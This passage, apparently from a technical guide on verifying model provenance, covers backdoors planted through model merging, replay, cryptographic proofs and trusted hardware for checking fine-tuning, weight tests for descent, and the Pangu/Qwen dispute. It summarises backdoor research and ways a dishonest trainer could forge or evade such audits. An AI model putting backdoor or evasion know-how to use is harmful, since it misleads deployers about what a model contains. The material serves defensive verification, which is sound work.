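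Attacking a merged model is harder if the attacker must control every parent rather than just one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which merged several seemingly benign models into one with a backdoor, assumed control of them all. The paper calls this assumption less realistic and examines whether controlling one seemingly safe parent is enough.

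A backdoor in a parent model can also affect tasks that the attacker didn't target. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) measured how often a trigger worked on those tasks. Merging raised the average rate from 56% to 70% for one known attack and from 40% to 59% for another.

As with parents prepared for quantization, valid signatures and a matching rebuild don't rule out any of this. The deployer has to test the merged model for harmful behaviour and compare it with the base model as well as the parents. The same applies to separate adapters that run together, because testing each one alone on the base doesn't test the combination. A signed test result for such a combination should include the digest of the file that lists the combination.

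## Fine-tuning and other steps that are hard to repeat

A plain merge calculates each new weight once, but fine-tuning adjusts the weights hundreds or thousands of times. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a tiny early difference affects everything after it. Outsiders often can't repeat the training anyway, because they don't have the data.

Suppose Acme fine-tunes a signed Granite model on its own legal documents and signs the result. A deployer wants evidence that Acme started from IBM's weights and trained them as stated. Acme can let someone repeat the training, supply a mathematical proof that the training was done as stated, or train the model on trusted hardware, which signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

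### What the fine-tuner has to record

In each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out which changes to the weights would make those examples more likely, and updates the weights. The update also depends on values carried over from earlier steps, such as the two running averages that AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps for every weight it trains. Saved weights alone are therefore not enough to repeat the next step, so *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the complete state of the program in each checkpoint.

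Acme needs to record:

- the parent's root digest and, for an adapter, its rank, its scale and its random starting weights;
- a digest of the training data after cleaning, and the order in which the program used it;
- the code, the library versions, and settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number format;
- the random seed and the program that turns it into random numbers;
- the type and number of GPUs;
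- checkpoints with the weights, the optimizer's averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data and in the learning rate schedule.

Training runs with the same seed and data can still differ if the hardware changes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from one seed. Ordinary data loaders also change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes. They avoid both problems by calculating each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and by defining the data as one fixed stream before dividing it among the GPUs.

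If the data is private, Acme can publish just its digest. Anyone who guesses a short, predictable record could confirm the guess by hashing it, so Acme should add a secret random value to each record before hashing. It should also put the digests of the parent, data and settings in a transparency log before training starts. Otherwise Acme could try many seeds and report only the run that gave the result it wanted.

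### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Training consists mostly of long sums, so the order of the additions matters, as it does for an importance matrix. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2. Adding them in two different orders produces different 32-bit results, which still differ after rounding to 16 bits. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently.

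Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on one type of machine. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the weights still diverged.

Fused multiply-add causes differences here, as it does in quantization. Numbers extremely close to zero also cause differences, because Apple GPUs replace them with zero while NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them.

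### Controlling the arithmetic

Srivastava and colleagues compute each layer in 64 bits and round the result to 32. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last bits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding removes. Occasionally the two results fall on either side of a midpoint and round differently, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a midpoint, and the auditor copies that choice where necessary.

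With these logs, all three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass through a small collection of Shakespeare. The auditor used only about 20 of the logged choices in each step.

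A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses could choose rounding directions to their own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues consider this attack weak because every choice must still be consistent with the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Gensyn, a company that connects customers with computing power from many untrusted providers, makes every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes Gensyn's library, RepOps. Each number in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums at once but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order, so it needs no rounding logs.

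This uses the GPU less efficiently. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA took 126% longer on an 80-gigabyte A100. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama took 67% longer on a 40-gigabyte A100 and 374% longer on a much smaller GPU. This version worked only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time.

Donaghy and colleagues have since extended RepOps to training on many GPUs. They used it to train a 1.61-billion-parameter model, Open-1B, from scratch, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the result bit for bit. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one such machine, so Gensyn asks many volunteers to certify individual steps.

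Exact repetition also works across hardware manufacturers. *CertiSum* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, with one GPU and with four. The runs matched in their loss at every step and in their final weights and optimizer state. A short fine-tuning run isn't much longer than this, so a fine-tuner could use such methods now if the software supports the model.

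### Settling a dispute between two trainers

Once honest runs give identical results, a deployer can hire two providers to do the same fine-tuning and compare digests. If the digests differ, at least one provider made a mistake or cheated. Arun and colleagues show how a referee with little computing power can find out which:

1. Each provider sends the digests of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs.
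2. The providers repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before, this time saving 20 checkpoints within the interval. They continue in this way until they reach the first step where their results differ.
3. Each provider sends digests of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the providers disagree.
4. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

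With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee may need only dozens of megabytes of memory, because it can break a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces.

The main drawback is that the model must be trained twice. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, two RepOps runs take about 4.5 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The deployer gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their digests match and no dispute arises, so the deployer should choose providers with no connection to each other.

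This arrangement suits a deployer who is commissioning a new model. An auditor can act as the second trainer for a model Acme has already published, provided Acme recorded everything and used arithmetic the auditor can reproduce.

### Repeating part of a run

An auditor can save money by repeating only some of the steps. In Xia and colleagues' method, the trainer first seals the whole record by publishing a digest that covers every step and checkpoint. The auditor then picks steps at random, loads the last checkpoint before each one, and repeats the training from there up to that step. The trainer can't prepare for the selection because the auditor makes it after the record is sealed.

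As with a quantized file, a random sample can easily miss a small change. An auditor who picks 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of picking at least one false step if ten are false, but only a 5% chance if one is. A single false step can break the link to the parent, because Acme could replace Granite's weights with another model's in that step and train honestly from then on. The first step would still start from IBM's weights, and every step after the replacement would pass an audit.

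To improve the odds, Xia and colleagues check a larger share of the steps with unusual changes in loss or unusually large updates. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, these suspicious steps included 9 of the 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of the 15 where the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method cut auditing time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but raised it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes for these comparisons knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The trainer also supplies the losses and update sizes, and can report ordinary values for a false step.

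Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is usually short enough to repeat in full, and an auditor who needs to confirm the parent model should repeat all of it.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an early attempt at partial replay. The trainer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier repeats the segments with the largest weight changes and accepts the run if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. The verifier has to allow some difference because repeating the same training on a different GPU doesn't produce exactly the same weights.

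If the verifier accepts an error of 0.001 in each segment, an attacker can shift a weight by that much each time and move it by 1 over 1,000 segments. Because the verifier checks the largest changes, the attacker also knows to cheat where the changes are small. Later researchers forged proofs that the method accepted, and Srivastava and colleagues attribute the weakness to the differences between GPUs. The method also needs a lot of storage. Saving GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding logs that Srivastava and colleagues use.

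A newer method, *OVIG* (2026), compares gradients, the directions in which each training step moves the weights. It sets a limit on how much they can differ by measuring how much honest runs vary. This avoids the need for controlled arithmetic, but an attacker can still try to stay within the limit. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is a good reason to prefer an exact match.

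### Zero-knowledge proofs

Acme can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a deployer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Acme first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights and data but hides them. It then produces a proof that the committed inputs lead to the stated result.

Checking such a proof is much faster than repeating the calculation, as a simpler technique illustrates. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether *C* × *r* equals *A* × (*B* × *r*). A wrong *C* almost always fails this test. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes 69 billion. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate method, called sumcheck, that works even when the verifier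 can't see the matrices. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Training is harder to prove than a single model answer because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries information from one step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The published systems also prove different things.

| System | What it proves | Largest model measured | Time to prove | Time to check |
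|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of ordinary training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, first called zkLoRA | Each update of a LoRA adapter | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per example, plus 3 to 9 for commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
| ZKLoRA | An adapter's part in producing certain outputs | 70 billion | About 47 seconds per adapted matrix, plus 55 for setup | 1 to 2 seconds per matrix |
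| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on test data | 13 billion, estimated from parts | About 2 minutes, plus commitments | Under half a second |

**VeriLoRA** (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, in *zkLoRA*) comes closest to what the deployer of Acme's model needs. It proves all three parts of a LoRA training step: running the model on an example, calculating how to change the adapter, and making the change. The base weights, the adapter and the training data can all stay private.

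Proving still takes far too long for most fine-tuning. A modest run of 1,000 steps with eight examples each would need 8,000 proofs. For a 3-billion-parameter model, generating them would take about 11 days on one A100, not counting the commitments, while ordinary training on the same examples would take about two hours. Unless Acme combined the proofs, the deployer would need about four hours to check them.

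The proof also has to refer to IBM's model. A commitment is different from the SHA-256 digest in IBM's signature, so a deployer can't compare the two directly. Since Granite is public, the deployer can recompute the commitment from IBM's signed files if Acme discloses the random values it used to hide the weights. The proof covers calculations on scaled whole numbers, so Acme must publish the adapter those calculations produced, because an ordinary training run would give slightly different weights.

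**ZKLoRA** (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025), despite its name, is a different system and proves much less. It lets a seller demonstrate a private adapter before a customer pays for it. The customer runs the base model and sends intermediate values to the seller, who returns the adapter's contributions and then proves that a fixed adapter produced them.

Roy and colleagues overstate what this proves when they describe it as verifying lineage. An adapter with matrices of the right shapes could pass even if it were full of random numbers or had been trained on a different model. The customer can judge from the outputs whether the adapter is useful, but the proof contains nothing about how the seller trained it.

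*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is named for "proof of training", but its proof covers only the finished model. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test data, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. This prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but doesn't show where the model came from. Liang and colleagues calculated their proof times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof could take longer.

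### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can vouch for a run that nobody repeats. The procedure for Acme's fine-tune would be:

1. Acme starts the training program in an isolated part of the processor that the machine's other software can't read or change.
2. The hardware computes a digest of the program.
3. The program hashes the parent, the data and the settings, trains the model, and hashes the result.
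4. The hardware signs a report with the program's digest and the digests from step 3, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The deployer checks the signature and compares the parent's digest with IBM's.

Acme's data stays private, and the deployer has almost nothing to compute. But the deployer has to know what the program does, because a training script that can load an extra file of weights halfway through would still produce a valid report. Acme should therefore publish the source code, and the deployer should be able to rebuild the program and get the same digest as the one in the report.

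Attestable Builds, a system presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, compiles ordinary software inside trusted hardware. The hardware signs a statement linking the source code to the result, so developers don't have to make their builds reproducible. Someone quantizing a model with llama.cpp could use the same method, since the work needs only a CPU.

Fine-tuning usually needs a GPU too, so the protection has to cover the GPU and its connection to the processor. NVIDIA's H100 has a trusted mode, which slows training somewhat. In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara still listed hardware attestation as a future feature of their framework, because it depended on an Intel technology for linking protected processors to GPUs. Without that link, somebody could change a model after the processor checks it and before the GPU uses it.

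*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses trusted hardware only to check the training. The provider trains on ordinary machines, divides the run into blocks, and records the values at their boundaries. The client then recomputes selected blocks inside trusted hardware, several at once if necessary. This has less overhead than doing the whole run inside trusted hardware, but it has the drawbacks of sampling, and the check accepts small numerical differences.

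Trusted hardware has also failed repeatedly. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by measuring side effects such as timing, and by attaching equipment to the memory of a machine in their possession. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting a signing key from even one GPU removes all the guarantees. An attacker with the key can sign a genuine-looking report of training that never happened.

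Physical attacks matter especially here because the fine-tuner, whom the deployer wants to check, may own the machine. A report from a large cloud provider's machine is better evidence than one from a computer in Acme's office, if the provider has no reason to help Acme cheat. Deployers should also reject reports from hardware with known, unrepaired flaws.

### GPU quantizers and importance matrices

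Quantizing a model with GPTQ or AWQ is also hard to repeat, though to a lesser degree than fine-tuning. Both methods run sample text through the model on a GPU. AWQ uses the results to find the input channels that matter most and rescales their weights before rounding. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error.

A tiny difference can spread through GPTQ's calculation. Suppose GPTQ rounds the weights 1.4, 2.3 and 1.4 to whole numbers in turn and carries about half of each rounding error over to the next weight. (The real method spreads each error over all the remaining weights.) The exact share is calculated from the sample text, and two GPUs get 0.4999 and 0.5001. The first GPU then rounds the weights to 1, 2 and 2, while the second rounds them to 1, 3 and 1.

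| Share passed on | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4999 | 1.4 becomes 1 | 2.49996 becomes 2 | 1.65 becomes 2 |
| 0.5001 | 1.4 becomes 1 | 2.50004 becomes 3 | 1.15 becomes 1 |

The GPUs disagree by 0.0002 about the share, and two of the three stored values change.

With llama.cpp, the publisher can avoid this problem by publishing the importance matrix, which is how Liu and Tsai were able to rebuild bartowski's files. Publishing the equivalent data is less practical with GPTQ, which needs a square table of statistics for each group of weights that share an input. For Llama 3.1 8B, these tables would take about 16 gigabytes, as much as the 16-bit model itself.

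A publisher using GPTQ or AWQ can instead run the quantizer on trusted hardware or with controlled arithmetic like that of RepOps. Controlled arithmetic requires a controlled version of every operation the quantizer uses. For an ordinary GGUF file, only the calculation of the importance matrix needs either method. A hardware report could show that the matrix came from the stated model and text, which its digest alone can't. Somebody still has to read the text to judge whether it was a reasonable choice.

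### Choosing between the three

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the fine-tuner | 126% more time for LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps | Days of proving for hours of training | Some loss of speed |
| Cost of checking | Up to a full training run | Seconds per training example | One signature and a few digests |
| Largest language model tested | 14 billion parameters | 13 billion, one example at a time | Limited by the protected memory available |
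| Who sees private data | The auditor | Nobody else | Only the isolated program |
| What the deployer must trust | The auditor, or one honest trainer among several | The cryptography and the proof software | The manufacturer, the program and the secrecy of the keys |
| What it covers | The steps that somebody repeats | Every step with a proof | The whole protected run |

If the training data is public, replay is the best choice. It gives the strongest evidence for a moderate amount of computation, and anyone who doubts an auditor can repeat the work. The auditor can also read the data, which is important because a run on harmful examples passes all three kinds of check if it is reported accurately.

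If the data is private, Acme can give one auditor access to it under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor can sign the result. If Acme can't show the data to anyone, trusted hardware is the only affordable option for now. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust, but they will make sense only for small, valuable models until proving becomes much faster.

All of these methods depend on what Acme decides before training. Acme can't produce a hardware report for a run that has already finished on an ordinary machine. If it also didn't keep the data, settings and checkpoints, the deployer has only the finished weights to examine.

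## Testing weights for descent when the record is missing or doubted

A model's weights contain evidence of where they came from. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent weight by weight. Two models that started from different random numbers don't have this resemblance, even if their developers used the same data. A deployer can therefore compare the weights of Acme's legal model with Granite's to test for descent, even without a signed record.

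A test for descent can report that two independently trained models are related (a false positive) or miss a real relationship (a false negative). If IBM is searching for unacknowledged copies of Granite, a false positive leads to a false accusation. If a deployer is checking Acme's claim to have used Granite, a false positive means the deployer accepts a false parent.

### Comparing weights and matching hidden units

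The simplest test is the cosine similarity of two models' weights, which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It works well on ordinary fine-tunes, but anyone can defeat it by reordering the model's hidden units, the intermediate values inside each layer.

Reordering a layer's hidden units can make its weights look unrelated to the parent's without changing what the layer computes. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, with input weights 3 and −1 and output weights 2 and 5. Ignoring the nonlinear step between them, the layer multiplies its input by 3 × 2 + (−1) × 5 = 1. Swapping the units gives input weights −1 and 3 and output weights 5 and 2. The layer still multiplies by 1, but the cosine similarity between the old and new input weights is −0.6. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and its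 similarity to the base model fell by 0.993, from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the numbering of hidden units as evidence of descent. Their basic test pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Unit 5 of a fine-tuned model still tends to match unit 5 of its parent, whereas the pairing between unrelated models is random because the numbering was arbitrary from the start. They can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement between independent models.

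Researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of these models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2.

Shuffling also defeats this basic test, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second one. Many language models compute each hidden unit using two input matrices. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once by each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the units means reordering both matrices in the same way, so the pairings still agree. This test also found all the related pairs, even after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers with newly trained ones of twice the width. Its results are not exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and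 1, as p-values should be.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and one comparison of them gave a p-value of 0.027. A tester using the customary limit of 0.05 would have wrongly called them related. Related models score so much lower that a far stricter limit would miss almost none of them.

### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury avoid matching hidden units by using a product of weight matrices. In each block of a language model, a small network called an MLP calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ by its input matrix *W*ᵢₙ gives *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ. Reordering the hidden units leaves *M* unchanged, as in the two-unit example, and so does doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights.

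Training tends to give the entries on *M*'s diagonal the same sign, so their sum, the trace, is large compared with the matrix as a whole. A large trace shows that *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ belong to the same trained block, but it can't establish descent, because independently trained models develop the same pattern. Thakur and Khoury found that a related pair scored higher on this measure than an unrelated pair only 41.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

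They therefore subtract the shared part and compare the rest:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*

Here tr(*M*) is the trace, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a toy example, the original model has the product (−5, 1; 2, −3), where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Compared model | Its product *M* | Similarity of *M* | Similarity of *R* |
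|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the original | (−5, 1; 2, −4) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Independently trained | (−3, 2; 0, −5) | 0.83 | 0 |

The shared part interferes less with the comparison in real models. On small GPT-2 models, subtracting it reduced the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015, but comparing *M* without subtracting it also separated every related pair from every unrelated one.

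To get a score for the whole model, the program:

1. calculates *R* for every block of both models;
2. compares every block of one model with every block of the other, giving less weight to blocks with an unusually weak trace pattern;
3. finds the one-to-one pairing of blocks with the highest total similarity;
4. averages the similarities of the paired blocks;
5. calls the models related if the average exceeds the highest score of any independently trained model with the same architecture.

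The main language model benchmark used GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters.

| Model compared with the original | Score |
|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 or more |
| Merged with a LoRA adapter | 0.996 or more |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| With 30 to 70% of its weights removed | 0.855 or more |
| Independently trained, or trained from scratch to imitate the original | 0.004 or less |

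Any threshold between 0.004 and 0.855 would have classified all 45 of these pairs correctly, but only 24 of the pairs were unrelated. Even if those 24 were independent trials, a test with a true false positive rate of 12% would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. The pairs also came from few original models, which weakens the estimate further. On a set of 159 pairs of simpler networks, the test again made no errors, but the gap was narrower, with the lowest related score at 0.58 and the highest unrelated score at 0.20. Testers therefore need to set the threshold separately for each architecture.

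Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, a community fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The seven independent models scored close to zero. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven stayed below 0.00005, but they list 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. With seven independent models, the method can't give a p-value below 1 in 8, although the wide gap in scores suggests that errors are much rarer than that.

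The trace pattern appeared in six model families: GPT-2, BERT, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The study did not measure error rates for descent in all six. For Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, it checked only that shuffling a known derivative left its score unchanged. The quantized models were quantized with a simple uniform method, so the result for a Q4_K_M file could differ. The test also can't compare models with different numbers of layers or different widths.

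### Tests that run the models

Some tests compare activations, the values inside a model as it processes text, which requires access to both models' weights. Several of these tests use a similarity measure called CKA, which can produce serious false positives. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated sets of activations, with 200 text samples and 8,192 values per sample. With so many more values than samples, any two samples look about equally different in every model, and CKA treats this shared pattern as similarity between the models. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias.

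A tester without access to the weights can compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena count how often the suspected descendant and the supposed parent choose the same next token, then compare this with how often the parent agrees with unrelated models built for similar purposes. Suppose the suspected descendant agrees with the parent on 560 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model agrees on 480. The difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

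Two models' predictions can agree for reasons other than descent, such as shared training data or training one model on another's answers. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a real relationship. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models did.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for descent using the order of the parent's training data. Models tend to remember recent training examples better, so a derivative's memory should reflect the order in which its parent was trained on them. The tests give exact p-values, but outsiders can repeat them only if the parent's developer discloses at least part of that order. The tests also need either a lot of output from the suspect model or several newly trained models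 for comparison.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. A developer upcycles an ordinary model by expanding it into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and training it further.

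HonestAGI's paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in every layer, which gave a curve for each of four kinds of attention matrix. The curves for Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, but developers can reuse code without reusing weights.

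Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Somebody later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine.

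HonestAGI's correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it reduces a matrix of millions of weights to one number. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried the same measure in a study of more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs of independently trained models often scored high, and their scores overlapped with those of different-sized models from the same series.

In a second, much stronger analysis, Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, compared the embeddings of Pangu and Qwen, which are the lists of numbers each model stores for its tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, using the 101,486 tokens in both vocabularies. This rotation should be random for unrelated models, but here it was close to a reordering of the 5,120 coordinates. It scored 3,862, where an exact reordering would score 5,120.

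Zhang's formula gives a p-value below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Zhang warns that rounding errors make such values look more extreme than they are, and that an unlucky error could account for half the score. Even half the score would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The attention and MLP weights also matched.

Similar training data is unlikely to explain a link between models. Zhang trained four small models, using two random starts and two datasets. The method linked models with the same random start, even when their data differed, but did not link models that shared only their data.

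Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses weights from Qwen. Huawei denied this, but the published evidence supports it. The comparison is symmetric, so it can't show which model came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months earlier. The statistics also don't show how the weights got into Pangu or how much of its ability came from them. Huawei could answer much of this with checkpoints from the start of training, since a model trained from scratch would begin with random weights that don't match Qwen's.

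### Deliberate evasion

Someone who wants to hide a parent can disguise the weights or train them further. Shuffling and rescaling the weights defeat the simplest comparisons but not centered residual signatures. Further training is a greater threat. Thakur and Khoury trained a small network specifically to lower its score. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by only 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. They did not try this on a large language model, so their result gives no reason to assume a larger increase there. Zhang suspects that aggressive retraining of the embeddings could also defeat the method used on Pangu.

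A developer can avoid inheriting weights by training a new model to imitate the parent's answers. Weight tests then correctly show no shared weights, so a licensor can't use them to enforce a license's ban on imitation.

A dishonest publisher may also want a model to look more closely related to a respected parent than it is. Thakur and Khoury's score rises with the share of blocks that two models have in common, so copying some of the parent's layers into the model would raise its score. The tester should therefore look at the scores of individual blocks as well as the average.

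### What a test adds to a signature chain

A lineage test can provide evidence that a signed statement names a false parent. If Acme names Granite as the parent and the test finds no relation between the two models' weights, Acme has to explain why. A low score doesn't prove that Acme lied, since long training can also lower it, as with CodeLlama. A test can also reveal a parent that the publisher left out, such as a third parent of a merged model that lists only two, but only if the deployer thinks to compare the model with that parent.

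A high score doesn't show that the derivative is free of tampering, because a copy of Granite with a backdoor still descends from Granite and should score close to 1. In the GPT-2 tests, a full pass of extra training lowered the score only to 0.980, and the small edits an attacker can hide in a quantized file would change it far less. The score also can't reliably identify the exact parent, because models fine-tuned from the same base resemble one another.

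Chen and colleagues developed a more sensitive measure, which compares the main directions in which each layer's matrices act. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of one dataset, older measures stayed at 0.998 or higher, while theirs fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. A deployer could use it to look for extra training in a file that the publisher describes as a plain quantization. Because quantization can also lower the score, the deployer would first have to quantize the parent without further training and measure that copy for comparison. A lower score for the publisher's file would only suggest extra training, and the deployer would still have to test what that training changed.

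## Checking a whole chain before using a model

Suppose a law firm wants to run a file called `volunteer-acme-Granite-legal-Q4_K_M.gguf`. IBM trained and signed an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, and Acme fine-tuned it on legal documents and signed the result. A volunteer then converted Acme's model to a 16-bit GGUF file, quantized that to 4 bits, and signed both files. Acme and the volunteer also signed a lineage statement for each step they performed.

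The firm should start with the file it has and work back to IBM, because each lineage statement contains the digest to look for next. It can't start from IBM's signature, because IBM signed its model before Acme's existed.

### Following the digests back to IBM

The digests in this table are invented and shortened.

| Check | What to fetch | Digests that must match | Signer to accept | Kind of evidence |
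|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4-bit file | The file and its signature | SHA-256 of the file is f3a1, as in the signed list | The volunteer | Signature |
| Quantization | The statement, the 16-bit GGUF file and the importance matrix | Subject f3a1, inputs b7c4 and 66d0 | The volunteer | Asserted, or re-derived if somebody repeats it |
| Conversion | The statement and Acme's folder | Subject b7c4, parent e07d | The volunteer | Asserted, or re-derived if somebody repeats it |
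| Fine-tuning | Acme's signature and statement | Root digest and subject e07d, parent a94b | Acme | Asserted, unless Acme has a hardware report or an auditor repeats the training |
| The original model | IBM's signature | Root digest a94b | IBM | Signature |

The parent's digest in each statement has to match the subject digest in the next. If any such pair differs, the firm has no evidence connecting its file to anything further down the table.

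CoSAI advises consumers to check each signer's identity against a written policy before they check the files. The firm should therefore decide in advance which accounts it accepts for IBM, Acme and the volunteer. It must not copy the names from the signature files, because an attacker's signature file contains the attacker's name.

An identity consists of an account and the login service that authenticates it. IBM's verification command specifies the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. If the command didn't specify the login service, a different service could authenticate somebody else under the same address. The text above the command spells the account in lower case, but the firm should copy the spelling in the command because Sigstore requires the exact identity that the signer used.

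For the last row, the firm needs only IBM's root digest, which is in the signature file. The standard verification command also requires IBM's 16 gigabytes of weights on disk. A short script that checks the signature and reads the digest would avoid the need to download the weights.

If every check succeeds and the firm's own rebuilds match, the firm knows that its file is an exact quantization of the weights Acme released. It must still trust Acme's claim that those weights came from Granite. The firm has to trust Acme anyway, because Acme chose the training data. A false claim about the parent would mainly affect the license and the firm's ability to react if IBM withdrew a Granite release.

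### What a missing signature costs

The damage from an unsigned step depends on whether anyone can repeat it. Suppose the volunteer signed the 4-bit file but left no record of the conversion. The firm can convert Acme's folder itself, trying the llama.cpp release that the volunteer used for quantization. If the result has the digest b7c4, the firm no longer needs the missing statement, because a matching rebuild is better evidence than a signature.

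The firm can't repair a gap at the fine-tuning step in this way. If Acme never signed its folder, the volunteer's signatures and the rebuilds lead back only to a folder with the digest e07d, and the firm has no proof that Acme made it. IBM's signature doesn't help, because no trusted party has linked IBM's digest to e07d.

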